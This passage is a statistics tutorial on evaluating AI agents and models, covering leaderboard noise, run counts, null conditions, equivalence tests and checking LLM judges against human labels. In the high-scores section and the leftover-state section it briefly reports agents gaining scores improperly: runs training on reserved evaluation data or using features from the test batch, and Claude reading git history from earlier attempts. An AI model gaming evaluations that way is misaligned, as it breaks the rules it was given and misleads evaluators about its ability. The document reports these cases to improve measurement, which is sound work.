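*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an A/A test on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. The researchers, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, entered its model Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. One entry was rated 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

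The 17-point gap is well within the noise. The stated intervals were about ±21 points for both entries, so each contains the other's rating. If these are 95% intervals, the difference has a standard error of about 15 and a z of 1.1. The result passes as an A/A test, but it shows that two entries for the same model can rank four places apart on the leaderboard.

A developer who entered the model twice and published only the better rating would have gained from that noise. Each entry's error averages zero, but the higher of two ratings is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors. This rises to 1.5 for the best of ten identical entries and 2.2 for the best of 50. With a standard error of about 11 points, as for the Aya entries, publishing only the best rating would add about 6, 17 and 25 points on average. Repeating the whole procedure wouldn't expose this bias, because the best rating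 would again be too high on average.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. They also simulated how much such testing raises a score, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated variants differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model.

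Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the two Aya ratings had overlapping intervals and that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis found that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a better variant, which Arena considers part of a benchmark's job, from choosing a lucky one. This distinction is sound, since two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of more than two standard errors, so the higher-scoring version was probably better. But the 11-point estimate applies to ratings based on 3,000 votes, and the Aya-Vision-8B intervals imply a luck effect about twice as large for the same number of variants.

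Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. If a rating combined 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 from after the release, three-fifths of the original bias would remain, while a rating based only on the new votes would have none. *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published in May when the site was called LMArena, introduced a "provisional" label for models with fewer than 2,000 new votes, but only if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had dropped that condition. Any model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes. Developers may still test several variants.

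The same selection can happen inside a team. The old agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the best of five runs would be about 1.9 points too high on average. Comparing the new agent's best run with a single run of the old one would produce almost half of the four-point gain even if the two agents were equally good.

High scores can also come from breaking the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs produced programs that broke the task's data rules. Five trained on labelled data reserved for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The seven highest scores all came from these runs. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the spread between the pairings' averages.

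Choosing the best of several attempts is reasonable when the chosen attempt is what gets used. A finished program keeps its quality when someone runs it again, but an agent's lucky run is much weaker evidence of how its next run will go. The researchers rejected the programs that broke the rules, picked the best of three on the evaluation data and scored it on flights that were not used to choose it. The median result was 0.0081 better than from one attempt.

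### How many runs the team needs

The team can now work out how many runs would settle the question. The 89 flips give the difference between two runs of equally good agents a standard deviation of 2.36 percentage points. If the new agent is about as noisy as the old one, averaging K runs of each gives

standard error of the gap = 2.36/√K points

A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance, known as 80% *power*, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. For a true gap of Δ points, this gives

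K ≥ (2.8 × 2.36 / Δ)²

| True gap | Runs per version | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 11 | 8,800 |
| 1 point | 44 | 35,200 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. With one run of each version, the team had only a 40% chance of detecting a true four-point gain, so its first result was likely to be inconclusive. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses the same calculation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run and gets 9 runs per agent for a 2-point gap and 36 for a 1-point gap. For a 1-point gap, the lowest standard deviation it measured, 0.7 points, would require 8 runs, and the highest, 1.8 points, would require 51. A team should therefore measure its own noise before using another team's number of runs.

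It should also decide in advance what size of gap would matter. Wang points out that with enough runs, even the difference between a model that succeeds 61% of the time on every question and one that succeeds 60% of the time will be statistically significant. A gap that small may not justify changing agents.

The calculation assumes that tasks vary independently. When they don't, as with the shared Python seed in Bounite and Iklassov's study, totals vary more than the flips predict. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*. The variance in that study was 1.7 times the predicted value, which raises the number of runs needed for a 2-point gap by the same factor, from 11 to 19.

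Wang describes two ways to estimate run-to-run noise, which can be checked against each other. One uses the variation on each task, as the flips do, and the other uses the spread of the total scores. The two estimates should agree if tasks vary independently, and the second will tend to be larger if they don't. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, reports both kinds of variation for three runs of one agent on 26 tasks, but a standard deviation calculated from only three totals is uncertain by about half. It also reports a consistency statistic that adjusts for shifts common to all tasks in a run, so the statistic can look good even when those shifts move the totals.

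The team decides on five runs of each version, counting the initial runs, which gives it a 97% chance of detecting a four-point gap. It fixes the number beforehand because adding runs until the result became significant would mean choosing a favourable moment to stop, much as a developer might choose a favourable leaderboard entry.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
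| Old agent | 240 | 249 | 233 | 236 | 242 | 240 (60%) |
| New agent | 256 | 251 | 264 | 259 | 250 | 256 (64%) |

The gap is still four points, and its standard error has fallen to 1.05, so z is 3.8 and the p-value is below 0.001. The team became interested in the new agent because of the first pair of runs, so that pair might have been lucky. Without it, the gap is the same and z is 3.4.

The totals show no sign of overdispersion. Their variance is about 36 within each version, below the 44.5 predicted from the flips. But ten runs are too few to rule overdispersion out, and the true variance could be more than twice the prediction. The team can avoid assuming there is none by testing the ten totals directly, using only their own spread. This gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the new version's higher score on these 400 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

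For a claim about similar tasks outside the benchmark, the team has to include task-sampling noise. It averages each version's five results on every task, subtracts one average from the other, and calculates the standard error from the 400 differences. If the standard error is 1.2 points, in line with the earlier estimate, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1.6 to 6.4 points. The new version very probably scores higher on such tasks too, but the gain could be less than half of what the team measured.

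More runs would not help if the judge or the harness favours the new version, because averaging would not reduce that advantage.

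## Finding bias in the test setup with null conditions, positive controls and deliberate changes

Repeating an A/A test can reveal a bias that favours one arm. Suppose the team runs its old agent against itself five times, always with one copy in the slot that the new agent occupies in the real comparison. That copy beats the other by 18, 4, 15, 6 and 17 tasks. Each gap is below the 19 tasks needed for significance, so all five tests pass when judged separately. But the average gap is 12 tasks, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.05 points. Chance alone would produce an average that far from zero only about once in 200 tries. The two arms were probably not identical, in which case most of the new agent's four-point gain is in doubt.

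### Tracking down the difference between identical arms

| Possible cause | How it favours one arm | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The arm that goes second meets whatever the other arm left behind | Reverse the order |
| Time of day or date | A provider is slower, or a model or tool has changed | Interleave the arms, then repeat on other days |
| Caching | One arm reuses stored results or compiled code | Clear the cache before both arms, or fill it for both |
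| Leftover state | Old files give hints or use up disk space | Start every attempt from a fresh copy |
| Machines | One pool is faster or less crowded | Swap the pools |
| Provider errors | One arm hits more rate limits, and the harness counts them as failures | Count errors separately for each arm |

Swapping a suspected cause between the arms is more informative than removing it. If faster machines gave the second arm its 3-point lead, swapping the machines should move the gap from +3 to −3, a change of 6 points. Putting both arms on the same machines would only move it to 0. With five pairs of runs before the change and five after, the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points in both cases, so the swap gives a z of 4 and the removal a z of 2. If the gap stays with the same arm after the swap, the machines did not cause it.

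Each test should change only one part of the setup. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results, rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks and a move to a less restrictive scaffold. The earlier score was clearly wrong, but we can't tell from the total increase how much each change contributed.

Leftover state can help an agent as well as harm it. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier attempts. An A/A test would show a gap if one arm always ran second. If the arms were interleaved at random, the test would show no gap because both would benefit equally, but both scores would still be too high. Removing the fault requires a fresh environment for each attempt.

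Dates are harder to control, because a provider can change a model without notice. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark on building AI infrastructure, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.6% of its tasks and GPT-6 Sol 38.9%. In a footnote, the researchers say they noticed possible degradation of GPT-5.6 Sol around the four days in September when they tested it, which may explain part of the gap. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) recommends tracking variation between repeats of one condition separately from variation between conditions. If a task passes 90% of the time on Monday and 50% on Friday under the same condition, something outside the experiment has probably changed.

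### A design with two nulls

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, built such checks into an experiment on whether techniques that make a language model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. One technique, quantization, stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Another, early exit, skips some of the model's layers. Kaplan applied several techniques to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 220 prompts that asked for English or Chinese prose, short programs, arithmetic, and solutions to harder problems with checkable answers. An LLM judge, shown only the prompt and the response, rated each response from 1 to 7.

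Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice for every prompt to get two reference answers. A technique's score is its own rating minus the average rating of these two answers. In a pilot with only one reference, a weak reference answer raised every technique's score, and about half the variance in a technique's score was shared by all techniques. Adding the second reference cut that share to 12%.

The two reference samples also form an A/A test on the study's own prompts. They differed by −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Because both samples come from the same model, the expected difference is zero even if the judge is harsh, lenient or mistaken. A persistent gap would suggest that something treated the two samples differently, such as a judge that changed between batches or a bug in the analysis.

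This comparison never touches the code that implements the new techniques. Kaplan covered that code with an *implementation null*, an arm that runs through it but should produce the same quality as the unmodified model. The arm uses speculative decoding, in which a cheaper draft model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model gives token x the probability q(x) and the full model gives it p(x), the strict rule accepts x with probability

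min(1, p(x)/q(x))

After a rejection, the program draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). The chance of getting x by acceptance is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The chance of getting it as a replacement is max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The two add up to p(x). Suppose the draft model writes "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the full model writes each half the time. The rule accepts five out of seven "yes" proposals, which make up 50% of all proposals, and changes the other 20% to "no".

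The draft model's proposals shouldn't affect text quality, but a bug in the caches, the verification step or the code that ends a response could. On Qwen, the implementation null differed from the references by +0.05 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.16. During development, it revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

Together, the nulls narrow down where a fault lies. If the two reference samples differ, the judge or the analysis is suspect. If they agree but the implementation null differs from them, the new code is suspect. The guarantee holds only up to rounding, so even when the full model acted as its own draft model, the strict rule rejected 0.7% of its proposals.

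A team testing an agent can often build its own implementation null. For example, if the new version adds a step that shortens long tool results, the team can run that version with the step changed to return its input unaltered. The agent should then perform like the old one. If it doesn't, the code around the new step is affecting the score.

### Positive controls

A broken test that always reported zero would pass both null conditions, so Kaplan also included two early-exit settings that had lost quality in an earlier experiment. Before the run, Kaplan recorded predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but measured them at 1.07 and 1.67 points, about 1.8 and 1.6 times the predictions. Kaplan attributes the difference to harder problems and a different way of sampling answers. The controls are good evidence that the test can detect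 a loss of this kind, but weaker evidence that the size of the loss would carry over to another set of prompts.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the same approach to changes in a model's behaviour. Forty versions of two models each answered questions about self-interest twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as many as chance predicts. As a positive control, Kaplan trained one model on subtly harmful medical advice. That model gave the acceptable answer to the self-interest questions 12 points less often (interval 8 to 17) than a version trained on correct advice.

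On an agent benchmark, the simplest positive control is a reference solution, a worked answer that should pass. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in their own environment. On 22 tasks, the solution failed the task's own tests. Ten more tasks produced no verdict, and one task's environment wouldn't build. An agent's failure on any of these 33 tasks would not have been evidence about the agent. The researchers excluded the tasks, treating the problems as faults in their own setup rather than defects in the benchmark.

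They also ran an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. It failed all 33 remaining tasks, but on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it got full marks on 23 of 146 airline and banking tasks. A more demanding control is a solution with one required step missing or one value changed. On 33 other τ²-bench tasks, the grader correctly failed the agent that did nothing but rejected only 53% of these slightly wrong solutions on average.

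These controls require no calls to a model, so the team could run them on all 400 tasks before testing either version. But they check tasks one at a time and don't show whether the benchmark can detect a difference between two agents. To check that, the team could run the old agent with a model known to do several points worse. If the scores come out level, the benchmark may be missing real differences, so a clean A/A test is not reassuring.

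### Why "no significant difference" is not "equivalent"

The gap between the arms in the team's first A/A test was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +6.1 points. The data are consistent with a setup that favors the second arm by 5 points, so they don't show that the arms are equivalent.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the same mistake in psychology. In one journal, 108 articles used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result alone.

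An experiment can show that a difference is smaller than a margin m, which the team should choose in advance, but not that it is exactly zero. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is −m or lower, and the other that it is +m or higher. If the team can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, it can treat the arms as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The 90% interval leaves 5% in each tail, and the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%.

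Significance and equivalence are separate questions, which makes four outcomes possible. With a margin of 0.3 rating points, Kaplan's study contains all of them:

| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples of Qwen, all prompts | −0.05 (−0.18 to +0.08) | No | Yes |
| Implementation null on Llama | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |
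| Qwen quantized to 3 bits | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | Yes | No |
| Two samples of Qwen, hard problems only | −0.33 (−0.72 to +0.07) | No | No |

In the bottom row, both samples come from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Forty prompts with widely varying ratings were too few to show that.

Kaplan chose the 0.3-point margin before the run as the smallest difference of practical interest. Where nothing practical suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available resources could reliably detect, which means a wide margin for a small study. The team has a practical basis for its margin, which should be no wider than 2 points because a bias of that size would account for half of its four-point gain.

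To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors. That is 1.64 for the 5% tests plus 1.28 for the power. For the team's A/A test, the number of pairs of runs is

K ≥ (2.93 × 2.36 / m)²

which gives 6 pairs for a margin of 3 points, 12 for 2 points and 48 for 1 point. This is slightly more than it takes to detect a gap of the same size.

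*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matches the original, none of which stated an equivalence margin in advance. It also compared two compression methods on 1,000 mathematics questions from the benchmark GSM8K. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, yet on 17.7% of the questions one method was marked correct and the other incorrect. The paper calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions, but it uses a z-value of 0.84 for power where Lakens uses 1.28. Because a chance result can cross either margin, 2,730 questions give only 60% power, and about 3,780 are needed for 80%.

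### A null that missed zero

When Kaplan repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the implementation null was significantly below zero, at −0.14 points, so an arm that should have matched the references apparently did not. Whatever the cause, the difference was too small to matter by Kaplan's own standard, since its 90% interval of about −0.25 to −0.03 still meets the test for equivalence.

Chance could explain this. With two nulls on each of two models, at least one of the four intervals will miss zero about 19% of the time even if nothing is wrong. Kaplan's follow-up makes a real fault more plausible. The deficit was largest on the hard problems, at 0.46 points, and a more lenient version of speculative decoding that uses the same code showed almost the same loss there. The draft model on its own showed no loss on those problems. The speculative arm's answers to them were also longer, averaging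 1,185 tokens against 874 for the reference. Excluding every prompt that had an unfinished response made no real difference.

Kaplan then tested whether rounding was responsible by using the full model as its own draft model. The difference on the hard problems was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.56 to +0.24, so rounding could explain all of the effect or none of it. Forty prompts were too few to tell, and the cause remains unknown.

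On Llama, the lenient version scored −0.10 against the references, but the strict version scored −0.14 through the same code, so the loss can't be attributed to leniency. An arm that uses new code is best compared with a null that uses the same code.

### Changing something that should not matter

Neither null condition can reveal a fault that affects the references and the new arms equally. Finding such a fault requires changing one thing that should not affect the score, in every arm, and checking whether the score changes. The alphabetical tool list in Bounite and Iklassov's study is an example.

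Anthropic's experiment with memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is another. It began when the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's cluster used the benchmark's recommended resources as both a guaranteed minimum and a strict limit, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt, while the leaderboard's provider was more lenient. The engineers tested six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no cap at all. Three of them show the pattern:

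| | 1× | 3× | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Change in score from 1× | – | About +2 points (p = 0.40) | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Between 3× and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the rise. Extra memory can also help by making more approaches workable. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

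Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed minimum and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, set so that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. It suggests 3× as a reasonable limit for this benchmark. The score rose by about 2 points at that limit, with a p-value of 0.40, which implies a 90% interval from roughly −2 to +6 points. The 3× limit therefore clearly reduces crashes, but it could still change the score by several points. An equivalence test would be a better standard, because a difference is more likely to count as "within noise" when there are fewer runs.

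The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With ten attempts at each of 227 problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2, where removing both the memory and time limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points across models. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that kept timing out under the limits, including one that trains an image classifier. A team whose score changes should therefore check which tasks account for the change. Slow model replies and repeated requests also used up time available for solving the tasks.

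The same limit can affect one arm of a comparison more than the other. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a time limit stopped 12.6% of a large model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of a small model's, though the two ran on different hardware. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench mostly ran out of time instead of finishing with a wrong answer, so a longer limit might change their scores more than those of stronger agents.

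The team therefore needs to know whether the setting changes the *gap* between its two versions, not just their scores. This takes more runs because the measured gap is noisy at both settings. With five runs of each version at each setting, the change in the gap has a standard error of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change, the team would need 22 runs of each version at each setting. It makes sense to start with the limits that the two versions hit at different rates, which the team can find by counting timeouts and crashes in its existing runs.

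Changes to the scoring take much less compute, since the team can apply them to stored outputs. Singh changed the filter that extracts the final answer from a small model's responses to GSM8K, and the score went from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses. The treatment of failed requests is also worth varying. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the scores it publishes, it normally reruns such cases until no errors remain. *Benchmarks as Software* left infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of all attempts, out of its analysis of why agents fail. If the four-point gain appears under only one of these rules, the team should find out why before reporting it.

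### Names, folders and operating systems

Some influences are easy to miss because people don't think of them as settings. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether a coding agent would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the instructions didn't name a provider. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under a user account called "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path the agent read. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the agent preferred Azure or had followed the hint. Repeating the test under a neutral account name would have shown which.

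Folder names can have a similar influence. Microsoft reports that when a path contained words such as "test", "demo" or "poc" (for "proof of concept"), agents skipped authentication, simplified error handling and wrote fixed values into the code. It gives no figures for the size of the effect, but expects it to be weaker when the instructions are specific. Running the same tasks in a folder called "poc-api" and in one called "project" would be an easy way to measure the effect.

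The operating system had a more visible effect. When Microsoft gave four models the same instructions on Linux and Windows, several chose Microsoft's .NET framework on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Installed tools also matter, because a developer's machine may have a language server, which checks code as it is written and can warn an agent about a mistake immediately. In a bare container, the agent may not discover the mistake until it tries to build the program. Microsoft recommends using neutral paths and recording the operating system, tool versions and settings for every result.

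An apparent lack of effect should be interpreted as carefully as a clean A/A test. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not significant, and scores from repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. With so few questions, the test couldn't rule out an effect of several points.

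### When the change alters what is being measured

Few people would object to a neutral folder name, since it only removes an accidental hint. The right memory limit is less clear, because tight limits favor agents that work economically and generous limits favor agents that make good use of heavy tools. Anthropic considers both legitimate to test, but a score from one can't substitute for a score from the other.

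One way to tell whether a fix only repaired the test or also changed it is to compare the rise in the score with the share of attempts that the fault had spoiled. If a fix stops crashes in 2% of attempts and the score rises by 1 point, the fix may only have stopped the crashes. If the score rises by 5 points, either the agents are solving tasks in ways they couldn't before or noise has added to the rise. The comparison doesn't show which version of the test is better.

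That depends on what the score is meant to describe, as does the choice of scaffold. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) compares testing a model to testing an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, where the result holds only for the conditions in the tunnel. A complete agent is more like a racing car, whose lap time properly includes the effects of the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

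Fixing a setting can also remove part of the ability being tested. A lockfile, which lists the exact version of every software package a project uses, makes coding tests more repeatable. Microsoft points out that without one, the agent has to choose its own packages, which is a skill worth testing. Similarly, a language server makes a test more realistic for an agent that will work on developers' machines, but less realistic for one that will run in a bare container.

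Kaplan's study of behaviour shows that results can depend heavily on a setting an operator might change just to save money. A model trained mostly on harmful medical advice was indistinguishable from one trained on correct advice when both could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions was 30 points lower. Neither setting is a fault in the test, so a developer who plans to offer both needs to test the model in each.

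The team faces the same question about its time limit. If the new version is slower and runs out of time on more attempts, a longer limit would widen its lead. That would be a fair correction if the limit exists only to keep down the cost of running the benchmark. But if customers won't wait longer than the limit, slowness is a real weakness of the new version, and the team should leave the limit as it is.

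## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement with the grader

Repeating a test can show that the team's LLM judge is consistent, but not that its verdicts are right. To check the verdicts, the team needs a *human reference set*, a sample of attempts that people have labelled independently of the judge. Much of the work is collecting good labels, because the team would learn little about the judge from labels that were careless or came from the wrong people.

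### Choosing attempts, criteria and raters

The sample should include attempts from every system in the comparison, because a judge may be accurate on one system's style of answer and not on another's. It should also include both attempts that the judge passed and attempts that it failed, because people who checked only the passes would never find a good answer that the judge had rejected.

The team has 4,000 attempts from its five runs of each version. It picks 200 of the 400 tasks at random and takes one attempt at each, 100 from the old version and 100 from the new. The judge passes about 62% of attempts, so the sample includes plenty of both passes and failures.

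Random sampling works less well when one verdict is rare. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined how often models make up facts about their users. Its judge sorted about 144,000 claims into four classes, and the researchers drew 100 from each so that even the rarest class was well represented.

The next step is to write down what counts as a pass. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes two designers rating whether a design is "playful". One takes the word to mean creative language and the other bright colours, and a judge given the same word would face the same ambiguity. The guide recommends revising the criteria until experts agree on what passes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three annotators first practised labelling shared items, discussed them and discarded the practice labels. In the main round, they had to quote the words that went beyond the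 evidence, which made it easier to see why two people disagreed.

At least two people should rate each attempt, and they should be able to tell a correct result from one that is only plausible. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the choice of raters matters. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. One LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on which quality was rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

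Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, which made them useless for comparing systems. Agreement among raters therefore does not show that they are rating the right thing. Expertise alone may not explain the gap between the crowdworkers and the experts, because the experts also rated everything a second time after seeing one another's scores.

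### Hiding the judge's verdict

The raters should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the system, and the attempts should come in random order. Asking raters to correct the judge's verdict can bias their ratings and may not save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag quotations from community conversations with themes, some with tags suggested by a language model and others without. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people accepted so many of them that the overall distribution of labels changed. Grading the model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance, although its answers were the same.

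*RobustMAD* (2026) reports that experts agreed with its judge 93.8% of the time. The experts saw the judge's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and could only agree or disagree. The paper acknowledges that blind scoring reduces the influence of the judge's score on the experts, but describes it as too laborious because each answer needed five separate scores. The 93.8% measures how often experts accepted the judge's score, which is probably more often than they would have chosen it themselves.

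### How far the people agree

The simplest measure of agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. The team's two raters agree on 182 of the 200 attempts, or 91%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each rater passes 120 attempts, or 60%. If they had assigned those passes at random, both would pass 36% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6) and both would fail 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52%.

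*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The team's raters have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.81.

The team should calculate agreement between the raters before they discuss their labels. In Narayanan's data, the experts' agreement on a similar chance-corrected scale was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's scores. The first figure is the better guide to how clearly the criteria separate good work from bad.

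Agreement between human raters provides a baseline for the judge's agreement with them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models for undesirable behaviour towards users. Its judge agreed with individual raters almost as closely as the raters agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.76 respectively on the same 90 responses.

Human raters sometimes agree too little to provide a standard. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked raters whether scientific questions had later been answered. Kappa was only 0.17 between people but about 0.60 between models. The labels would have looked fairly reliable if the researchers had compared only the models. The paper recommends using fewer categories, with conditions that raters can check, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before evaluating a judge.

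A judge may agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still make mistakes that they don't. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how models respond when a user disagrees with them. On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, the judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts. The paper takes this as a sign that the distinction is difficult. But when both experts gave the same answer, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time, so it was also failing on cases that people found clear. Its agreement with the experts' shared answers rose to 85.2% when the four answers were merged into two.

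### Settling disagreements and keeping labels unseen

The team now needs one label for each attempt. A third person decides the 18 that the raters disagreed on, without knowing the judge's verdict. Other projects use a fixed rule. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), where raters looked for errors using the same instructions as the judge, an error counted only if both raters flagged it. That rule works well when a team wants to be sure an error is real, but it marks the judge wrong for reporting a real error that only one rater noticed.

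Combining several people's labels also tends to raise the judge's measured agreement, because one person's mistakes no longer count against it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three people individually and with their majority label, and agreement was 0.08 higher with the majority label. The same effect may raise the judge's kappa, which uses settled labels, relative to the 0.81 between two individuals.

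A team that uses labelled attempts to improve the judge's instructions needs different ones to test the result. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) adjusted a judge's prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro matched human labels better on 540 texts. Its agreement was 0.56 on those texts but 0.35 on 108 held-out texts. With the same final prompt, agreement fell by no more than 0.02 for any of four other judge configurations. The prompt had probably been fitted too closely to DeepSeek's mistakes on the first set, because harder texts would have lowered the other configurations' agreement too.

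Repeated tuning of a judge's prompt can also raise its measured agreement with human raters by chance. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), about 50 revisions raised the judge's kappa from 0.37 to 0.55, but an unchanged prompt's kappa could vary by about 0.13 from run to run. Choosing the highest-scoring revision would partly select for luck, as choosing an agent's best run does. The researchers therefore ignored small changes and tested revisions on additional items.

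The team tuned its judge on attempts outside the 200 used in the comparison. The team will need to repeat the comparison with human raters when the judge or the agents change. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to LLM judges but still periodically checks them against human grading.

### The judge against the reference set

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
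|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| People fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The judge and the people agree on 178 attempts (114 + 64), or 89%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35, or 53%. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.77.

A different 200 attempts would have given a slightly different value. An approximate standard error is

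SE(κ) = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/N) / (1 − pₑ)

The team's standard error is 0.047, which gives a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.86. Halving the width would take 800 labelled attempts. The team could also use the bootstrap to get an interval. If raters check several criteria per attempt, the bootstrap should resample whole attempts, because one misunderstanding can affect several labels for the same attempt.

Many papers describe kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect". The team's interval covers parts of two categories. More importantly, the boundaries are conventions, set without regard to how difficult the task is or what the grades are for. A kappa of 0.77 could be excellent for rating essays but poor for checking whether a booking exists.

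Kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts in the sample. In the team's table, people confirm 88% of the judge's passes and 91% of its failures. At those rates, a sample split equally between passes and failures would give a kappa of 0.79. On an easy benchmark where the judge passed 95% of attempts, kappa would be only 0.38, although the judge and the people would still agree 88% of the time. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 50 passes and 50 failures to avoid this effect and found a kappa of 0.82, but kappa could be lower across all the outputs the judge graded.

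Percent agreement alone would be worse. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that if people mark a criterion as met on 10% of items, a judge that always answers "not met" will agree with them 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

### Five names for one number

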